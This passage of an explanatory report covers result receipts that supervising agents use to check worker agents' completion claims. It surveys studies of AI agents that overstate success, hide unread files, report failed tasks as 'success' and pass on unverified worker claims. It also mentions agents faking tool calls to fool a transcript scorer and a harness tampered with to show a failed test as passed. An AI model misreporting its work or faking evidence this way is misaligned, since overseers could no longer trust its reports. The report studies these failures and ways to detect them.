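# Result receipts from AI workers: how supervising agents accept work, record failures and decide on retries

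## Supervisors, workers and the claim that a task is done

In a hierarchical agent system, one AI agent assigns parts of a job to other agents and combines their results. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a command line, in a loop until it stops. The supervisor is the agent or ordinary program that assigns a task and decides whether to accept the result. The worker is the agent that carries out the task. A run is one worker session, from the assignment to the session's end. An artifact is anything a run creates or changes, such as a file, a database record or a trained model.

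At the end of each run, the worker reports that the task is done, and the supervisor, which has seen almost none of the work, must decide whether to build on it. A result receipt is a machine-readable record, returned with the result, that is meant to help with that decision. It lists what the worker changed, what it measured and which checks it ran.

### How a supervisor delegates

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent splits a research question among several workers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others ran overlapping searches on 2025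 supply chains, yet all three could truthfully have reported that they had researched the semiconductor shortage.

A course at the University of Texas at Austin teaches the same four items as a contract. The worked example in its *Sequential subagents* asks a worker to find out why a schedule PDF is out of date. The worker must return the cause, the file and line that show it, and one minimal fix. It may not edit anything, and it must stop after one falsifiable cause or 12 minutes. A task written like this already contains most of a definition of done, meaning the conditions, set by the supervisor before the work starts, that a result must meet to be accepted. The semiconductor instruction contains no such conditions, so nobody could have said whether a given answer completed the task.

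The worker usually knows little beyond the task. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for building such systems on Claude ("subagent" is Anthropic's word for a worker), a worker normally starts with a fresh context, which includes none of the supervisor's conversation or tool results. The supervisor passes it one string of text, which has to contain any file path, error message or earlier decision that the worker needs. The worker also has its own standing instructions and tools. The developer can restrict the tools, for example so that a reviewing worker can read files but not change them. The exception is a "fork", a worker that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far.

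When the run ends, the supervisor receives only the worker's final message. It can wait for this report, in which case the call returns with the status "completed", or carry on and receive it in a later turn. "Completed" means that the run is over and the report has arrived, whether or not the task succeeded. Before the supervisor reads the message, Claude Code, the Anthropic program that runs these workers, scans it for text that imitates system tags, permission settings or turns of a conversation, but not for false statements.

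A worker's report is short so that the details of its run stay out of the supervisor's context. Anthropic's guide to subagents in Claude Code recommends a worker for any side task that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results, logs and file contents that nobody will need again. A worker can read dozens of files and send back a paragraph. A supervisor that read every run in full would fill its own context with that material and add the cost of processing it a second time. In Anthropic's 2025 data, multi-agent systems already used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as ordinary chats.

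The UT Austin course warns that when one agent summarises another's findings, source links, qualifiers and open questions disappear first, and that a summary of the summary may keep only the conclusion. This is teaching advice, and the course gives no measurements for it, but it fits how these systems work, since a supervisor often condenses the worker's report again before passing it upward. The course recommends passing on a file path instead of a summary. The artifacts are usually still where the worker left them, so a supervisor with the path can open them.

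### The invoice example

Suppose a supervisor asks a worker to fix a rounding error in an invoice program and add a test. The worker later replies that it changed three files and that all 42 tests pass. Other sections of this report return to this example.

This is a better report than "done". It has numbers in it, and each of them could be checked. But the supervisor still does not know:

- which three files the worker changed, why a rounding fix needed three, and whether the run changed anything else, such as a database record or an installed library;
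- where the changes are. Claude Code can give a worker an isolated copy of the code, so the report may be true of a copy and false of the program that the supervisor has in front of it;
- whether the worker ran the tests at all, and if so, whether it ran them before or after its last edit;
- whether the 42 include the new test. If the program had 42 tests before the run, then either the worker added none or an old one has gone;
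- whether the new test fails on the old code. A test that passes both with and without the fix gives no evidence about the fix;
- whether the program now rounds in the way that the business wants.

The last item differs from the rest because no evidence from the run could settle it. Suppose an invoice has three lines, each with 1.4 cents of tax. If the program rounds each line, the tax comes to 3 cents. If it rounds the sum, 4.2 cents, the tax comes to 4. Either rule could be correct, and the task doesn't specify which. A usable definition of done would require that the code round the tax once, on the invoice total, and that the worker add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, keep every existing test and have it pass, and leave files outside the invoice module alone. With these four conditions, the supervisor can at least tell which facts it is missing.

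### Doing the work, claiming it, accepting it, and being right

The worker's reply is a completion claim, a statement that a task is done, which the supervisor should treat as unproven until something has checked it. It is easy to mistake the claim for a finished task because "done" in ordinary speech covers four separate facts: the worker did some work, it claimed that the work was complete, the supervisor accepted the claim, and the work is correct. Each of the first three can be true when the next is not.

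A worker can finish a task without claiming that it is done. For example, it might correct the rounding function and then reach its turn limit before reporting the fix. Current versions of Claude Code return the worker's output marked as partial, but the fix may be complete and correct on disk. A supervisor that starts from scratch will either repeat the work or apply the fix a second time on top of the first.

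*Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (Joshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which a reviewing agent compares workers' results with the user's original request. In one task, a worker had to rewrite a database query. Its version printed the expected results, but two columns held text where the task called for integers, which a person reading the printout would not have noticed. The reviewing agent noticed and refused the result. A second worker converted the columns to integers and kept all 500 rows, and the repaired query passed the benchmark's official check.

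*Acceptance without correctness.* In one case from Joshi and colleagues, keyboard and reboot tests run to verify the work disturbed a working desktop on a Windows virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside another one. A repair worker restored the expected picture on the screen but reported that the interface was still stuck. The official checks passed the machine anyway, so the worker's report was accurate and the checks were at fault. Joshi and colleagues picked these cases after the fact, as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common either kind is.

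A supervisor can also refuse correct work. If the invoice fix is sound but the worker sends no evidence for it, a strict supervisor will refuse it, which is reasonable given what the supervisor knows.

Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, build a similar separation into the rules of a multi-agent system. They distinguish execution, claim, acceptance and completion. A worker may propose completion and submit evidence, but only a separate verifier, which can read the work but not alter it, can accept the claim. They define completion as the publicly visible outcome of acceptance, so, as they acknowledge, a wrong result that the verifier accepts still counts as completed. In their records, 1,791 of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome (99.5%) ended in success, but they warn that this is neither a task-completion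 rate nor a measure of reliability. The study covers one system with a single operator, and only 17 of the events came from production use. It can support the claim that the distinction is workable in software, but not that it improves results.

A user's request can also remain unmet even when each worker has met the definition of done for its own task. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an application that seems to work until somebody reloads the page and finds that a login requirement is not met. Their reviewer therefore always checks the work against the original request, not the plan derived from it.

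### Two precursors

Programs delegated work to each other long before language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) set out rules for sharing a problem among the processors in a network. A processor with a task to delegate acts as its manager and announces it. Idle processors send bids, and the manager awards a contract to the bidder it rates most suitable. That contractor may split the task and award parts of it to others, becoming a manager in turn, which creates the same kind of hierarchy as today's supervisors and workers. Smith demonstrated the protocol on a simulated network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic.

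The contractor in this scheme sends an interim report when it has done part of the task and a final report when it has finished. Apart from addressing information, a final report has slots for the contract's name and a description of the result, but none for evidence. Smith defines the job of the manager's "report acceptance procedure" as deciding what to do with the report's contents. Unless the user writes something stricter, the procedure adds them to the contract's stored results, so the manager accepts the contractor's claim without checking it. The failure Smith discusses is a processor going down, in which case the manager announces the contract again. It does not do so when a contractor returns a wrong answer in a properly formed report. Accepting reports unchecked by default was perhaps reasonable for processors running known procedures on sensor data, but it is a much worse choice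 for a language model, which can write a fluent report about work it did not do.

Continuous integration, a practice from software development, starts from the opposite default. Developers merge their changes into a shared codebase at least daily, and an automated build with tests verifies each merge. Martin Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024), a rewrite of an article from 2001, follows one change. The developer runs the tests on her own computer, they pass, and she sends the change to the shared repository. She is not done until a separate service has fetched the changed code, built it on another machine and run the tests there. Fowler thinks this second build rarely catches something the first one missed, but he keeps it because code that works on the developer's machine can fail on another.

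Two rules from this tradition apply to agents almost unchanged. The first is that a result that is nearly right is still rejected. Both Fowler and the Agile Alliance, an association of software practitioners, say that a single failing test breaks the build. The second is that missing evidence counts against the work. In *Self Testing Code*, Fowler recommends assuming that any non-trivial code without tests is broken. Nguyen and Tran cite the acceptance tests and quality gates of continuous integration as a precedent for their design.

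The independence of the tests carries over less well. Fowler judges a set of tests by imagining an imp that makes small changes to the program, such as reversing a condition. If the set is sound, at least one test should fail whatever the imp does. The imp cannot change the tests, but the worker in the invoice example has to, since adding a test is half of its task. Rerunning all 42 tests on a clean machine would show that the worker's statement about them was true, but not that they are still the right tests.

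### What a receipt is, and what it is not

Three other kinds of record can look like a result receipt. The most common is the worker's prose summary. It may contain the same facts ("three files", "42 tests"), but a program cannot reliably extract them from a paragraph or detect that one is missing.

An activity log has the opposite fault. It records every step of a run, including the abandoned attempts, which is useful for finding out why a run went wrong. Anthropic added full tracing to its research system for that purpose, after users complained that agents were missing obvious information and the developers could not see why. A log of the invoice run might show the tests failing twice and passing once, with several edits in between. A reader would have to work out which of those events came last to learn whether the final code passed. A receipt describes only the state that the worker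 is offering for acceptance and the evidence for it. Logs and receipts work best together, because a supervisor who doubts a receipt can check it against the log.

A payment record, which is what "receipt" usually means, can show that a run cost two dollars, and a permission record can show that the worker was allowed to edit the invoice module. Neither shows whether the run fixed the rounding error or made it worse.

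The UT Austin course gives an example of a small receipt, a block of structured text with a status, a one-sentence claim, the file and line for each piece of evidence, the commands the worker ran, any open questions, and the path to a longer analysis written for people. The receiving program can reject a handoff that has no evidence before starting any further model work. It can also accept a partial result, as long as the status and open questions state exactly what remains.

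A receipt like this is still the worker's own account. A program can immediately detect an empty evidence field, but checking whether the evidence in a completed field is true requires opening the files or rerunning the commands, because a worker can falsely report that all 42 tests pass as easily as it can falsely enter "complete" in a status field.

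## How often workers' reports misstate their work

Published estimates of how often AI agents misreport their work range from about 2% to more than 80%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a misreport and which runs they included in the total. In nearly all of these studies, the agent was reporting to a person. None of them measured workers' messages to a supervising agent, so it's unclear whether workers report more or less carefully to a supervising agent than to a person.

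### False, unsupported and deceptive claims

A worker's claim that all 42 tests pass is false if it ran them and two failed. If it never ran them, the claim is unsupported, though it may still be true. The claim is deceptive only if the worker knows it is wrong or unfounded and makes it in order to be believed. A false report doesn't prove deception, because the worker may have misread an output or lost track of what it did.

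The three main studies define misstatements differently, and none infers the agent's intent. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compare the report with the agent's tool calls. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compares it with the state of the database after the agent finished. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, count claims that the records contradict and claims that go beyond the records, though they note that claims of the second kind may turn out to be true.

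A worker's intent matters to a supervisor mainly because it affects which evidence to trust. A careless worker's log is still a good record of what it did, but a worker trying to get past a check might tamper with the log too. Smyth and colleagues cite an example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

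### Work that the agent did not do

Smyth and colleagues' test, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a folder of files to review and asks for a one-page brief that includes how the agent scoped its review. The five scenarios are planning a software team's work from 519 documents, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and reviewing each of three code repositories of 100 to 221 files. Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' command-line programs, and four open-weight models (which anyone can download) ran in Claude Code. Each model did each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which leaves 1,140 runs. All the tools worked, and every folder fit in the context window of every proprietary model.

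A file counted as read if one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output, whether the main agent or one of its workers had opened it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the reports on those runs. It judged that agents explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 reports, didn't mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs and 54.6% of all runs. When the model repeated its judgements eight times, the 80.4% figure changed by less than one percentage point.

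Some of the explicit claims were far from true. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions are probably harder to catch. GPT-5.6-terra accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. A program checking the number 221 would have found no error.

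Each scenario contained one to four planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 720 of 1,237 defects (58.2%), while runs that read every file missed 342 of 1,055 (32.4%). Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them and 1.8% otherwise, so most of the misses came from unread material rather than from the false claim itself. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), partly because many of them came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But a supervisor told of a gap can assign the unread files to another worker.

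These rates shouldn't be applied to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus.

A second experiment is closer to the situation of a supervisor. Six Claude and GPT models repeated the five scenarios in 1,200 runs. In half of the runs the instructions required the agent to give substantial parts of the review to workers, and in the other half they prohibited this. Delegation improved the work:

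| | Delegation prohibited | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files read | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews with an admitted gap | 66 | 12 |

Users received fewer misleading reports in total, but when a review was incomplete they almost never got a warning. Among incomplete reviews, explicit false claims became less common (60.5% to 50.3%), while failure to mention the gap became more common. The two conditions left different reviews incomplete, so some of this change could be due to which gaps remained. Another plausible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a supervisor that did not do the reading can only report a gap that its workers mention. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's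 acknowledgment, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, that the model can pass on workers' claims without verifying them. They judged only the final report to the user, so the experiment can't show whether the information was lost in the workers' reports or in the supervisor's summary of them.

### Real work with the wrong conclusion

Yang and colleagues sampled sessions of ordinary use from SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents, and checked one report per session against the records of the work. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels. The developers had all opted into logging and worked in public repositories, so the rate in private company code could differ.

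Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* finds a much lower rate, with severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The two figures are compatible because Yang and colleagues count any unfaithful claim, including a wrong tally of to-do items, while Transluce counts only severe cases.

To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims, each of which a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted to be wrong or unsupported. They sorted them into four categories:

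- **Overstated task success** (69.3%). One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the change under review was in a contributor's separate copy.
- **Misreported observations** (13.3%). An agent created four to-do files and reported that the number pending had gone from 6 to 14. It was 10.
- **Faulty technical explanations** (12.4%). An agent blamed missing sound on one particular browser function, although nothing it had observed isolated that function as the cause.
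- **Misattributed evidence** (8.3%). An agent pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it described the previous version.

A claim can belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The shares may differ for claims that no user noticed.

In most of these examples, the agent did real work and had evidence of it. A receipt listing 225 passed tests would have been correct in every field but still supported the wrong decision, because the tests did not check where the code went.

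Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, and a tenth of the 286 cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude whatever the user did between messages, but include repairs the work would have needed even if the agent had reported it honestly, so not all of the time was due to the false report. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions.

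### Failed tasks with a status of "success"

Workers can report success on a failed task even when a status field makes them choose one value instead of describing the result in prose. Advani tested this with published runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" to a database, and a set of tests separately checks what it changed in the apps. Of 1,879 failed runs with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) were false successes, meaning that the agent reported success on a task that failed.

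The figure covers two of the four agent designs in the data. The other two, react and plan_exec, wrote "success" in all 2,602 runs where they wrote a status, so the field didn't show whether the agent thought it had succeeded. Including those runs would have pushed the rate up for that reason alone. Advani also left out 3,120 runs that stopped without writing a status. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current models would write.

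Advani's other dataset consists of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from a benchmark called tau2-bench, of which 1,730 failed. The models are newer and include Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed conversation for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I cannot", and classed 616 (35.6%) as false successes, 753 as honest failures and the rest as ambiguous. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and about 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, which might discourage false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because there is only one such domain, with only 15 cases.

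A supervisor needs to know how often a claim of success is true, which depends on how often tasks fail as well as how often agents misreport failures. Agents in the two AppWorld designs reported "success" 2,014 times, but 1,425 of those runs had failed, so about 71% of the claims were false. In tau2-bench, 8,146 conversations succeeded, and if all of those ended with a claim of success, only about 7% of such claims were false. Although agents misreported a substantial share of their failures in both datasets, a supervisor could reasonably rely on claims of success for some purposes in tau2-bench, but not in AppWorld.

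### Catching misstatements from the records

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool that splits a report into claims and has GPT-6 Astra compare each one with the record of the work. On 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which combines missed claims and false alarms and weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally, while the simple question scored 80.42%.

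These are good results, but the same team wrote the categories, the detector and the labels, and it acknowledges that the labels may share errors with the detector. The tool also needs a strong model to process the worker's records, which is part of the work the supervisor was trying to avoid by asking for a short report.

Advani got much worse results from language models as judges. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read tau2-bench conversations and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification, and confident closing language made the judges more likely to judge the task complete. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about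 0.83 on tasks unseen in training. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its alarms were false. It also did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

FaithDetector's advantage over these judges could come from a newer model, from checking individual claims or from the different material, and no experiment has separated these three explanations.

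Systems that already include a checking step often check badly. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems, with GPT-4o the most common model. They attribute 23.5% of the failures they identified to verification: 6.2% to stopping too early, 8.2% to a missing or incomplete check and 9.1% to a check that gave the wrong answer. These are shares of failures, not of runs, and a language model assigned most of the labels. In one of their examples, a system wrote a chess program and checked that the code compiled, but not that it followed the rules of chess. The share of failures due to verification is also cited as 21.3%, for example in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which attributes that figure to an analysis of about 200 runs.

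### Whether better models will report more faithfully

It is unclear whether the problem will go away as models improve. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models won't be enough to remove the failures they found, and note that adding a check against the overall objective raised one system's success rate by 15.6% with the same model. That result shows that system design matters, but not what a better model would have done.

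The per-model results from Smyth and colleagues are a more direct test:

| Model | Runs that read every file | Incomplete runs with a misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 94.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 82.7% |
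| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90.2% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two scenarios) | 0% | 85.0% |

The more capable models don't appear to be more candid, since the last column doesn't fall as the middle one rises. GPT-5.6-sol finished almost twice as many reviews as GPT-5.6-luna, but when it didn't finish, it was about as unlikely to admit the gap. Smyth and colleagues find no effect of capability on candour within the Claude or GPT family, although with only three models in each, they could have missed a modest effect.

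Advani's tau2-bench results vary even more, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. GPT-5.2 was the most honest model on that test, but its GPT-5.6 successors were the least candid on OverclaimBench. Honesty may not have declined, since the tests measure different things. Still, a supervisor shouldn't assume that a model with a good record on one kind of task will report as honestly on another.

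Training is a more likely cause than a lack of ability. If a grader sees only the final report, falsely claiming to have finished the work can earn as much reward as finishing it, and admitting that it is incomplete may earn less. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation but don't test it. They note that OpenAI has already tried to remedy the problem by training a model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

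The objection is partly right, though, because a model that finishes more of its tasks has fewer failures to misreport. A supervisor that accepted every OverclaimBench report that admitted no gap would have been right about the review being complete roughly 23% of the time with GPT-5.6-luna and 54% with Claude Fable 5. Further progress should raise that number on the same tasks, but people also tend to give better models longer and harder tasks, which fail more often. Agents do not seem more likely to misreport a failure when the task is harder. In Advani's AppWorld data, the false-success rate was lower among failures on the hardest tasks (70.1%) than on the easiest (88.2%).

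## What a result receipt contains

"Done" and "deployed and healthy" are hard to check because neither includes a version, a command or a measurement that a program could look up. A result receipt has a field for each of these. The example below covers the invoice task, with invented details that fit the worker's claim of three changed files and 42 passing tests. The program that runs the worker and its tools, which developers often call a harness, supplies the upper part, and the worker supplies the lower part. Codes such as 8f31c2a identify saved versions of the invoice program. An exit code is the number a command returns when it ends, by convention 0 for success.

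```
RECORDED BY THE SURROUNDING PROGRAM
task               invoice-rounding, attempt 1
starting version   8f31c2a
result version     c07be95
changed files      invoice/tax.py
                   invoice/pdf.py
                   invoice/tests/test_tax.py
not recorded       database writes, installed libraries

check 1            new test on the old code
  command          pytest invoice/tests/test_tax.py -k total
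  version          8f31c2a plus the new test file
  exit code        1
  output           1 failed: expected 4, got 3
check 2            all tests on the new code
  command          pytest
  version          c07be95
  exit code        0
  output           42 passed
check 3            test names, old code against new
  command          python tools/compare_tests.py 8f31c2a c07be95
  exit code        0
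  output           1 added, 0 removed

measurement        tax on sample invoice: 3 cents before, 4 cents after
  method           three lines with 1.4 cents of tax each

STATED BY THE WORKER
status             complete
purpose            tax.py: round once, on the invoice total
                   pdf.py: print that total, not the sum of rounded lines
                   test_tax.py: new test
not done           no check against real invoices (no access)
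open question      Invoices already sent keep the old tax.
                   Should they be corrected?
```

Each field helps the supervisor decide something:

| Field | What the supervisor decides with it | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Task and attempt | Which definition of done applies | Surrounding program |
| Starting version | Whether the worker began from the right code, and what to compare the result with | Surrounding program |
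| Changed artifacts | Whether the worker stayed within its limits, and what to review or undo | Program lists them, worker explains them |
| Measurements, with unit and method | Whether the result reaches a required value | Program, if it can take the measurement itself |
| Checks, with command, exit code and output | Which conditions have evidence, and which checks to rerun | Program |
| Reported status | Whether the worker is offering a finished result at all | Worker |
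| Work not done | What to assign next | Worker, plus any check that the program knows did not run |
| Open questions | What to settle or pass to a person | Worker |

### The same work with a poor receipt

Suppose the worker had returned this instead:

```
status         complete
verification   all tests pass
```

*Package the proof*, a lesson on building coding agents from the cloud-hosting company Vercel, compares such a result to a shop receipt that reads only "paid", with no total, date or merchant.

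With the full receipt, the supervisor can check the work against the definition of done. All three changed files are in the invoice module. The worker added one test and removed none. The new test fails on the old code and is one of the 42 that pass on the new code. The sample invoice comes out at 4 cents, as it should with rounding on the total, though this is only one invoice. The supervisor can also rerun any command on the version named beside it and compare the output.

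The poor receipt covers only one of these conditions, that the tests pass, and the only evidence for it is the worker's word. It omits the command to rerun and the version to run it on. Both receipts could describe the same correct fix, but with the poor one the supervisor has to go back to the files to check.

### Changed files and measurements

Vercel has the worker list every changed path with its purpose, then compares the list with the real changes and with the files that the specification expected. Version control software can already list the changed files, but only the worker can explain why it changed them. An unexpected path isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, a change to `invoice/pdf.py` looks odd in a rounding fix until the worker explains that the PDF code was adding up rounded lines itself.

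A list of files is coarse evidence, though. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places. At one of them, a button on a chart, it had added only the line that makes the tooltip code available, not the tooltip itself. The file had changed, so a program's list of changed files would have matched the report.

Measurements need to be reported with their unit and method. "Tax went from 3 to 4" could mean cents or euros, and the result depends on which invoices the worker measured. On an invoice with two lines carrying 1.4 and 1.6 cents of tax, both rounding rules give 3 cents, so a worker that measured only that invoice would see no difference between the broken code and the fix.

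### Commands, exit codes and output

A receipt needs both the exit code and the output of each check because either can mislead alone. In Vercel's example, a test command finds no tests but still exits with 0, the code for success, so only the output shows that nothing ran.

A successful command can also reveal a fault. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) sorts the outcomes of an agent's checks into three groups: the check exposes an error, supports a pass, or gives no usable result. If a command prints a file whose contents visibly contradict the task, that counts as exposing an error, even if the exit code is 0 and the agent doesn't notice. A supervisor that looked only at exit codes would count this case as a pass, along with the test command that found no tests.

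The exact command matters because it shows whether the worker filtered the output. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and untidy formatting, and kept only the lines containing the word "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Biome can print the same summary line when it has found problems, and the filter had removed any other lines. If the agent filtered in the usual way, by feeding Biome's output into a second command, the exit code would not have helped either, because most command shells return the second command's exit code by default.

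A receipt should also list the checks that don't apply to the result. *Anchor* (2026) tests agents on Odoo, a program that companies use for accounting and purchasing. A separate program inspects the final state of Odoo and records PASS, FAIL or NA for each rule. NA results don't count towards the score, but if the program left out the rules marked NA, a reader couldn't tell whether they didn't apply or nobody had checked them.

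### Work not done and open questions

Workers often leave something unchecked for good reasons, such as a missing password or a service that won't start. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) instructs its verifying agent to report such an item as "unverified", explain what it could not check and why, and never assume the item works. The paper also warns against replacing the missing check with a weaker one that a wrong answer could pass.

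An agent in the study by Yang and colleagues tested a plugin's start-up using a stand-in for the real application. Start-up took 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting the 19-millisecond result together with the fact that it came from a stand-in and that start-up in the real application still needs to be checked. More generally, they want each claim of completion to include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and whatever remains unverified. They have not tested whether people or agents make better decisions with such reports.

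A receipt should include empty fields rather than omit them. Vercel's result format has a list of deviations from the specification, and a worker with none to report must return an empty list. If the worker could leave the list out, the supervisor couldn't tell whether it had considered deviations at all.

The surrounding system also has to preserve what the worker reports as unresolved or incomplete. The system Nguyen and Tran describe stores unresolved questions in the task's state and does not allow the coordinating agent to report work as complete when the worker marked it "partial" or "not fixed".

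Supervisors risk rewarding doubt too much. Yang and colleagues point out that if an evaluation penalises only false claims, the safest report omits everything uncertain. The agent in the tooltip case could have avoided its error by withdrawing the claim about all seven places, but then the supervisor would not have learned where the work was finished.

### What the program can observe

In Vercel's exercise, the worker writes the command, exit code and output into its result, so this evidence is still self-reported. If the surrounding program fills in these fields from the commands it runs, the worker cannot invent them without interfering with that program.

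*Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes two ways to collect such records. The program that runs the agent may have hooks, which pass each prompt, tool call and reply to a recorder as it happens. If it has none, a proxy between the agent and its model and tools can record the traffic. Either way, readers of the records have to trust the hooks or proxy used to collect them. Even a valid digital signature does not show that the events happened as recorded or that the log includes every session.

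This trust can be misplaced even when nobody is cheating. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports a test in which the author's own harness stored a model's reply as complete and exited with 0, even though the reply had broken off without a signal that it had finished. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 unaltered records from several coding-agent programs and found 33 with faults that would mislead a reader, such as missing tool calls or the program's own messages recorded as the model's. Of those 33, 31 came from SWE-agent, so the choice of harness seems to matter a lot.

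The same study tampered with a harness so that a failed test appeared as passed, both to the model and in the record. It then compared the record with a separate log of programs' requests to the operating system. The tampering took effect in 11 of the 14 runs set up for it. The comparison flagged all 11, and none of the 14 runs without tampering. This was a small test of one kind of falsification, but it suggests that a second source is worth having for important checks.

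The "not recorded" line in the invoice receipt follows advice from *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). The paper recommends recording changes where they take effect and declaring whatever the system could not observe. It is about describing agent systems, but its advice also applies to single results. Without the "not recorded" line, a supervisor might see no database changes on the receipt and conclude that there were none.

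### How a program enforces the format

A schema lists the fields a record may contain, the type of value each one holds, and which fields are required. Most of these systems use JSON, a text format made of named fields, and a program can check a JSON record against a schema without using a model.

pkg.go.dev's *subagent* (2026), a small package for the Go programming language, shows the steps. The supervisor sends a prompt to a newly created worker, whose instructions should include the schema. When the worker finishes, the package tries to read its final text as JSON. If that fails, the supervisor gets an error. If the text is valid JSON but breaks the schema, for example with the status "done" where only "success", "partial" and "failed" are allowed, the supervisor gets a result with the status "failed" and the worker's original text in the summary. The text is worth keeping, because a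 worker that fixed the rounding error and then chose the wrong word would otherwise look like one that had achieved nothing.

The schema requires only a status and a summary. A third field, "findings", is optional and can hold any object, so "success" with the summary "Fixed." is a valid result. A stricter schema could require a command, an exit code and an output for each check, as Vercel's does, but a worker could still enter "ok" as the output. Some model providers can restrict a model's output to text that fits a schema, which would prevent malformed receipts but not false ones. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) notes a similar limit for definitions of done, which a program can apply exactly even if they omit something the business needs.

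Lee, Xu and colleagues produced one of the most detailed formats. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for a team of agents, using a judge's comparisons of each version's output with that of the version before. In their printed example, a machine-learning task about protein structures, the original instructions asked workers for "bullets + artifacts + open questions". After one revision, every worker had to return a "machine-checkable Handoff object" with 13 fields:

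- the agent's identity, the phase of work and its scope;
- the inputs it used and the assumptions it made;
- what it produced: artifacts, metrics, and any data formats that other agents would rely on;
- the checks on that work;
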